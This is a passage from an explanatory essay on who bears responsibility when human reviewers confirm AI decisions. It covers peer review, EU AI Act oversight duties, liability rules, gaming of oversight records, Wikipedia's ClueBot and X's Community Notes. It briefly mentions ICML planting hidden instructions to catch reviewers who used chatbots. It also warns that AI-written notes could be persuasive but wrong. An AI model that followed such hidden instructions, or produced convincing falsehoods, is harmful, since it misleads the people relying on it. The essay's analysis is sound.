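But responsibility is different from a share of the causes. Ruth is a convenient person to blame because it is easy to see what she contributed in 30 seconds. If she had spent 20 minutes with the receipts, her influence would be harder to separate from the software's, but it would be much clearer that she understood the case and could have prevented the mistake. If two surgeons discuss an operation at length and then make a reckless decision together, a patient can hold both responsible without knowing who first suggested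 it.

Deeper involvement therefore makes it harder to separate the causes of an outcome, but it can make the reviewer's responsibility clearer. The first effect may matter a good deal when a court has to decide who pays how much. Chiodo and colleagues are wary of holding the reviewer solely liable in any of their three arrangements, unless she was malicious or seriously negligent. Even then, they say, the designers should have built in safeguards.

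### Judgments that nobody owns

In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) proposes starting from the judgment instead of the people who contributed to it. Ye calls a judgment "unowned" if AI has shaped it and no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind it.

The main example is peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. One reviewer uses a chatbot to improve the wording of criticism she has worked out herself. Another submits criticism written by a chatbot that she can't evaluate. Only in the second case does nobody own the judgment. A reviewer can also own a criticism that a machine suggested if she has checked it and can defend it. Ye therefore thinks rules about disclosing or detecting AI miss the main question. In 2026 a large machine-learning conference, ICML, used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who had broken its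 ban on chatbots. This could show that a reviewer had used a chatbot, but not whether she understood her own review.

"Leila sells counterfeits" looks like an unowned judgment. Ruth could defend it only by pointing to three photos and a score. Anton has never heard of the shop, and Claire doesn't judge shops. Ye suggests that institutions identify which decisions need an owner. For each such decision, someone must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it.

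The marketplace might require this before it closes any shop that provides most of someone's income. If ten of Ruth's daily cases were of this kind and each took 20 minutes, they would take three hours and 20 minutes. She would have time for only 560 ordinary cases, so her daily total would fall from 960 to 570. This large drop gives an idea of how much reviewing time the marketplace saves by making nobody responsible for these decisions.

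A company could also adopt the proposal in name only. It might add a box to Ruth's screen that says "I take responsibility for this decision" and still give her only 30 seconds. She would then be formally responsible for the judgment, and the marketplace would have made her a moral crumple zone. Ye recognises that people can keep formal responsibility for judgments that a machine has largely shaped. The proposal comes from a short workshop paper that argues from two examples, so it doesn't show whether real companies would use such checkpoints well.

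Ye's other example, from journalism, shows why unowned judgments are hard to find. Journalists in Chinese newsrooms told researchers that they often used AI but were reluctant to discuss it with colleagues for fear of seeming lazy. Ruth has a similar reason to keep quiet, since she may lose her job if she admits that she mostly follows the score. But if she pretends to judge every case independently, Claire will go on believing that someone is checking the model.

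### Whom people blame and whom they should

People often blame whoever is closest to the harm. An article from NEBHE, the New England Board of Higher Education, suggests that one person's recklessness is easier to understand than many unseen people and forces. Blaming one person also lets us keep believing that bad things happen because of bad people. Elish adds that "human error" usually refers to the operator, although the system's designers are human too.

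Praise may follow a different pattern. Ye cites a 2025 study of co-creation with AI, in which the credit people gave depended on the type and amount of the AI's contribution and on how much initiative it showed. If we treated blame the same way, we would ask who took the initiative in setting up the system that closed Leila's shop, and Ruth would get fairly little of the blame.

Misplaced blame also has practical effects. Elish worries that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. If Leila accepts that her photos caused the problem, she may never ask for compensation. If Ruth believes that she was careless, she may try to concentrate harder when she should be complaining about the 30-second limit. If the marketplace dismisses her, her replacement will have the same limit.

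Whom people *should* blame depends on facts that outsiders rarely see. In Leila's case, the complaints matter most. Claire knew that reviewers found the time too short, and she could have tested this by giving a few of them two minutes and comparing the results. Because she didn't, she deserves more blame than anyone else in the table. Anton deserves some too, because he was entitled to expect reviewers to catch errors only if he had asked whether they could. If he had warned Claire and she had ignored him, nearly all of his share would pass to her. If her boss had ordered the limit and threatened to dismiss her, much of her share would pass to the boss.

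Ruth deserves little or no blame for a mistake that most careful people would have made in 30 seconds. If she had noticed the word "repaired" in one of the photos and clicked "confirm" anyway because she wanted to finish early, Leila would have a grievance against her. But the marketplace would still have to explain 19 wrongful closures a day, and Ruth's bad behaviour would account for only one of them.

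## Rules and arrangements that assign accountability

Many laws would count Ruth as a safeguard, even if she had only 30 seconds per case. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that give people a role in decisions governments make with software. He concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make flawed software look safe. He would instead require the institution to justify the software before anyone uses it.

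### What the policies ask of people

Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Another fourteen stress that an official must keep some discretion. The company behind COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, encourages staff to overrule it where appropriate. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines it precisely.

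A company or agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having someone click. The second kind assumes that people know when to overrule the software. American judges often overrule risk scores, but frequently to jail defendants whose scores favored release. Police in London using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The third kind usually requires officials to understand the software, yet Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more.

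Green's evidence doesn't show that oversight always fails. He mentions a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who caught many of a screening tool's errors, and Google's raters improved on their model when they took over the sentences it was unsure about. But the evidence is mixed enough that a law shouldn't assume a person will catch mistakes.

His second criticism would hold even if reviewers were better at their jobs. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies that produced the system blamed the investigators. The chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the companies had chosen to use it. Their choice looked safer than it was because an investigator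 was supposed to check each match.

An institution can also alternate between praising the software and praising the human. Austria's employment service promoted its job-seeker assessment algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it. Ivana's network could likewise justify dismissing reviewers by saying that its model outperforms people, then answer users' complaints by saying that people check the model.

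### Making the institution justify itself

Under Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency must first explain in writing why it should use the software. He would forbid some uses however accurate the software is. For other uses, whether an agency should use it depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far tests show the software can be trusted.

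| | Little judgment needed | Much judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy software** | People decide, with help from the software only where research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |
| **More trustworthy software** | Software makes most or all decisions. | People decide, with help from the software only where research shows a benefit. |

An agency that wants people and software to work together must test the combination, usually with laypeople first and then with the staff who will use it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. If something goes wrong, people can ask why the agency adopted the software, and staff answer only for what could reasonably be expected of them.

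Green writes about governments but notes that much of his analysis also applies elsewhere. The first stage would suit Leila's marketplace. Suppose the company takes 1,000 flagged shops, of which a careful panel has found 40 to be honest. Reviewers with 30 seconds per case save 20 of the honest shops, and reviewers with two minutes save 34. Claire would know that her 30-second limit closes 14 more honest shops per 1,000 flags than a two-minute limit would, or about 13 more a day in Ruth's queue, so she could keep the limit but could no longer say she believed it did no harm.

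The table is harder to apply to a social network. Recognising spam takes little judgment, but deciding whether someone is quoting a slur to condemn it takes a good deal. If the model is bad at quoted slurs, Green's default is that people decide alone, which isn't feasible for a network with three million cases a day. In practice, the network's alternative to using the model is often to leave the posts up without review.

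It is also unclear who should approve the software in the second stage. A city council answers to the city's residents, but a network's users live in many countries, and a government that could veto moderation software might use that power against its critics. Users could vote instead. Facebook tried this until December 2012, when about 669,000 people voted on new rules and 88% opposed them. Turnout fell far short of the 30% of users, about 300 million people, needed to make the vote binding, and Facebook adopted the rules, which also ended user voting.

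The EU's Digital Services Act takes a middle course. The largest platforms must assess what risks their services pose, for instance to free expression, and how their moderation systems affect those risks. They must do this every year, and also before launching features that are likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission can investigate and fine the platforms, but they don't need its permission in advance. This seems wise for decisions about speech. Censorship is less of a worry when a marketplace closes shops, so a regulator could reasonably demand a test like the one above before the marketplace launches its model.

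### Who must do what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the *provider*, who develops a high-risk system, and the *deployer*, who uses it. The table summarises the main duties in the European Commission's pages *Article 14* and *Article 26*, which reproduce the Act's text.

| | Provider (Article 14) | Deployer (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing people | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively and can understand its limits. | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. |
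| Automation bias | Enable overseers to stay aware of it. | No specific duty |
| Stepping in | Let overseers ignore or reverse the output and stop the system. | Suspend the system if it may pose a serious risk, and inform the provider and the authorities. |
| Follow-up | Let overseers detect unexpected behaviour. | Monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. |

Deployers must also tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A company that builds and uses its own system has both sets of duties. If it hires a contractor, the contractor's staff may oversee the system, but the company will usually still be the deployer because the staff use the system under its authority. The two articles impose no duties on the individual overseer.

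They also don't specify how much time she should get. A court could read "support" to include time, but Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Under Article 14, a provider might put a warning about automation bias on the reviewer's screen, but reading it would take up some of her 30 seconds. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms asked for evidence of human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart.

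### Which Web systems the duties cover

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. For systems that aren't part of a regulated product such as a medical device, the Act has a closed list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, credit and policing. Content moderation isn't on it, so neither article protects Ivana or Joseph when the network's model judges her post. Leila's shop probably falls outside the list too.

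The list does cover software that ranks applicants on a job site or decides whether a person gets a loan. If Joseph worked in the EU, software that evaluated his performance would count as high-risk, but the software whose decisions he reviews would not.

Small businesses are a borderline case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say software that scores a sole trader's creditworthiness is not high-risk if it uses only business data. If Ivana applied for a loan, her protection might depend on whether the lender also looked at her private account.

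According to the same draft, a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a human to take part. This avoids the GDPR's incentive to add a person just for show. Human involvement may still help show that the software does only preparatory or narrow procedural work. The provider can then claim an exemption, unless the system profiles people. The European Commission would also treat linked AI agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A job site couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third write the rejections.

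One duty in the Act does apply to content moderation. Until this year, every company that provides or uses AI had to ensure that its staff, and others who operate the AI for it, understood the AI well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened this duty, so companies now only have to take measures that support such understanding. A contractor's employee like Joseph still benefits, but a short course might now be enough to meet the requirement.

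### The later dates

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union says the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

A system already on the market when the duties begin to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A job site's ranking software launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, while a competitor's launched a month later would have to comply from the start. A company could also describe each update as minor, so someone will have to decide when many small changes add up to a significant one. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

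The regulation also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. The office can inspect premises, question staff and demand access to the systems. The power to question staff may matter most for reviewers, since a company might record in its documents that they have two minutes per case when they have 30 seconds.

### Suing over a reviewed decision

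Leila would probably care more about getting her $7,000 back than about who supervises the marketplace. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so the maker can be liable for a defect even without being at fault. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law.

The directive would be of little use to Leila, though, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the destruction of private data, but not lost earnings alone. A father in the EU who lost his family photos the way Mark did might have a better case if the company had deleted them. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if it refused. A third party's contribution to the harm wouldn't reduce the company's liability, although it isn't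 clear whether a contractor's reviewer would count as a third party. The father might also have to convince the court that software the company uses only to run its own service is a product.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases in which the victim must prove that someone was at fault. It would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to get and sometimes allowed courts to presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

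Even if the proposal had not been withdrawn, it might have done little for people like Leila, because its preamble excluded harm that follows from a person's own assessment when AI only gave them information or advice. The marketplace could have argued that the model advised Ruth and that she made the decision. The 30 seconds she spent would have helped the company make that argument in court, although they did almost nothing for Leila.

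In the EU, Leila's best claim might come from her contract with the marketplace or from the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to handle complaints promptly and diligently and lets users seek compensation for breaches. She could base either claim on the ten-week delay, which caused most of her loss, without explaining how the model works.

### Three proposals

Crootof and colleagues look to the rules for railways, nuclear plants and medical devices for lessons on regulating the person and the machine together. Charlotte Tschider (2024), an American law professor, argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that liability should move from the people in the loop to those who build the systems. She points out that people choose the data, design the model and test it, but contracts and legal doctrine often shield their companies from victims' claims. Chiodo and colleagues want legal duties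 to depend on how much the person in the loop can change. The table applies the three proposals to Leila's case.

| | Crootof and colleagues | Tschider | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marketplace | It must say what Ruth is there to do and give her the means to do it. | If it built the model, it pays for bad design even though Ruth confirmed the flag. | It must give her a real decision when a shop's survival is at stake. |
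| Its contractor | It must provide the training and time that the role needs. | It is less useful to the marketplace as someone to blame. | It needs staff who can make such decisions. |
| Ruth | She gets a job that a careful person can do. | Her click no longer protects the company. | She isn't solely liable unless she was malicious or seriously negligent. |
| Main objection | Regulators would have to assess many kinds of work that keep changing. | A developer may pay for working conditions that another company set. | A person can have a real decision on paper but no time to make it. |

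The objection to Tschider's proposal matters most if the marketplace buys its model from another firm. That firm may have warned that 4% of the flags are wrong and that reviewers need two minutes. If Claire still allows only 30 seconds, it seems unfair to make the developer pay for all the closures. It would be fairer to make each company liable for what it controlled: the developer for the model and the marketplace for the time limit. But then Leila might have to sue both and prove which one caused her loss. A court could let her recover everything from the marketplace, which could then try to recover part of it from the developer.

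Contracts could undo any of these reforms. Suppose the law makes the marketplace liable, but its contract requires Ruth's employer to reimburse it for each wrongful closure. The employer can't afford many of these payments, so it dismisses reviewers who make more than two wrongful closures a month. Ruth is no more likely to be sued than before, but she could still lose her job. A useful reform would therefore also stop companies from passing the consequences of wrongful closures to anyone who can't change the time limit or the model.

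Crootof and colleagues' proposal would help Leila most, because it could prevent the loss of her shop. A test of how many honest shops a reviewer saves in 30 seconds also answers the main objection to Chiodo and colleagues' proposal. Liability would then give the marketplace a reason to take that test seriously.

### Records and how to game them

Enforcing a rule about Ruth's working conditions requires evidence that outsiders can check. The simplest evidence is a record of what she saw. If the marketplace had stored an image of her screen, Leila could have shown that Ruth saw three photos, a score and no receipts. The logs that the AI Act requires don't guarantee such a record, since they come from the AI system and needn't show what the reviewer opened. A company could also put forty documents behind a tab that reviewers have no time to open, and later say that Ruth had all the information.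 The record should therefore show which documents she opened and for how long.

Even a complete record can't show that Ruth understood what she read. Ye also warns that detailed records of AI use can become a means of surveillance, leading workers to avoid the systems that keep such records. Ruth might stop looking up a seller's website if every extra minute appeared in her performance review. The company could keep the records for appeals and audits but forbid supervisors to use them to rank reviewers.

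Regulators who ask how long reviewers spend on each case could be misled by an average. If 90 cases take 30 seconds each and 10 take fifteen and a half minutes each, the average is two minutes. A company could also inflate the recorded times by disabling the "confirm" button for two minutes while the reviewer works on three other cases in other windows. An inspector would be harder to mislead if they saw the time spent on each type of case and the number of cases each reviewer closed per day.

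Override rates, which show how often reviewers disagree with the software, are easier still to manipulate. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. Suppose a regulator therefore expects reviewers to overrule the model in 5% of cases. Ruth, who has 960 cases a day, must overrule it in 48. If she picks them at random, she will save about two honest shops and leave about 46 sellers of fakes in business. She will still meet the target, while a colleague who overrules the model only to save 20 honest shops will miss it.

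Planted cases are a better test, as long as the company doesn't choose easy ones or let reviewers recognise them. An outside body could supply the cases.

A register could record who set each threshold and time limit, when, and on what evidence. With such a register, investigators in the election story would have identified the manager who lowered the threshold, even after he had left. A company could still avoid accountability by naming a junior employee who only enters the number, or a committee whose members all say they were outvoted. So the register should name someone who can change the setting and has the budget to deal with the consequences. If Claire could raise the time limit only by hiring 3,000 people, and her boss wouldn't pay for them, the register should name her boss too.

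Outside audits can check all of this. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to be audited every year, but the platforms choose and pay the auditor, who may want to be hired again. A company that knows when the auditors are coming can also give its reviewers more time that week. And if it shows the auditors only cases in which the seller appealed, the audit will miss sellers who gave up without appealing.

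Letting the auditor draw a random sample from the whole year would help. About 2% of the shops that Ruth closes are honest, so a sample of 1,000 closures would include about 20 mistakes. The margin of error would be just under one percentage point, enough to distinguish 2% from 5% but not from 2.5%. The auditor would also need someone to investigate each sampled shop properly. At 20 minutes per shop, that would take about 333 hours, a small amount of work for a marketplace that closes thousands of shops.

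Comparing several records makes cheating harder. If reviewers override the system twice as often after a regulator asks about the override rate, but still spend 30 seconds per case and miss as many planted errors, they are probably clicking "disagree" more often without reviewing cases more carefully.

### When reviewers help to make the rules

Joseph and Ruth work under rules and thresholds that other people chose. On Wikipedia, volunteers who check edits can also help decide how the software works. A program called ClueBot NG has undone vandalism on the English edition since 2010. Volunteers wrote it, and other volunteers had to approve it in a public discussion. Any editor can reverse its decisions and report its mistakes.

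The program's operators explain its threshold on a public page. They once let it undo up to 0.25% of good edits, and it caught about 55% of vandalism. They later reduced the limit to 0.1%, and it now catches about 40%. If 7,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, the stricter limit saves about 140 good edits and leaves another 1,050 bad ones for people to find. The operators therefore treat undoing a good edit as at least seven and a half times as bad as leaving an act of vandalism to a human. Ivana's network depends on the same kind of choice, but her customers can't look it up or argue with the person who made it.

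A newer tool, Automoderator, comes from the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers. Each language edition decides whether to use it and how cautious to make it. Editors can also resist the Foundation. In June 2025, it paused a test of AI-written article summaries after many editors objected.

Volunteers can still treat outsiders badly, and although they have no employer to fear, no employer is accountable for what they do. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) found that Wikipedia's quality controls, including its automated tools, drove away well-meaning newcomers. The people who shaped those controls were mostly established editors, whose own edits were rarely undone. Small groups can also take over, as on the Croatian edition, where administrators distorted articles about history and politics for about a decade before the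 wider community removed their leader.

Community Notes on X gives volunteers less influence over the rules. Contributors propose notes that add context to a post and rate each other's proposals. A note appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, X's software fits a formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

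The software estimates every term from the ratings. If the first two terms are ignored and two raters have viewpoints of +0.8 and −0.8, a partisan note with a slant of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.1 gets predicted ratings of 0.9 and −0.7. A more neutral note with a slant of 0.1 and a helpfulness of 0.6 gets 0.68 and 0.52. X's documentation gives a basic threshold of 0.40 for helpfulness, so only the neutral note would appear, even though the first rater's predicted rating is higher for the partisan one.

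In July 2025 X began a pilot that let AI programs write notes too. People still rate these notes, and the same formula decides which ones appear. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, defend this division of labour but warn that AI could write persuasive notes that are wrong, or more notes than people can rate. If volunteers give 20,000 ratings a day and each note needs 20, they can rate 1,000 notes a day. If AI triples that to 3,000 notes, each gets fewer than seven ratings on average unless more people help. Contributors might then judge notes by how convincing they sound.

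X publishes the program's code and data, so outsiders can check why a note appeared. That is more than Meta offers for its moderation models. But X writes the formula, can change it without a vote, and doesn't have to find anyone to defend a particular note. Suppose an AI-written note wrongly says that Ivana faked her screenshot. The AI's developer can say people approved the note, each rater can say she was one of many, and X can say it only applied the formula. Ivana could ask for more people to rate the note, but none of them would owe her an explanation.
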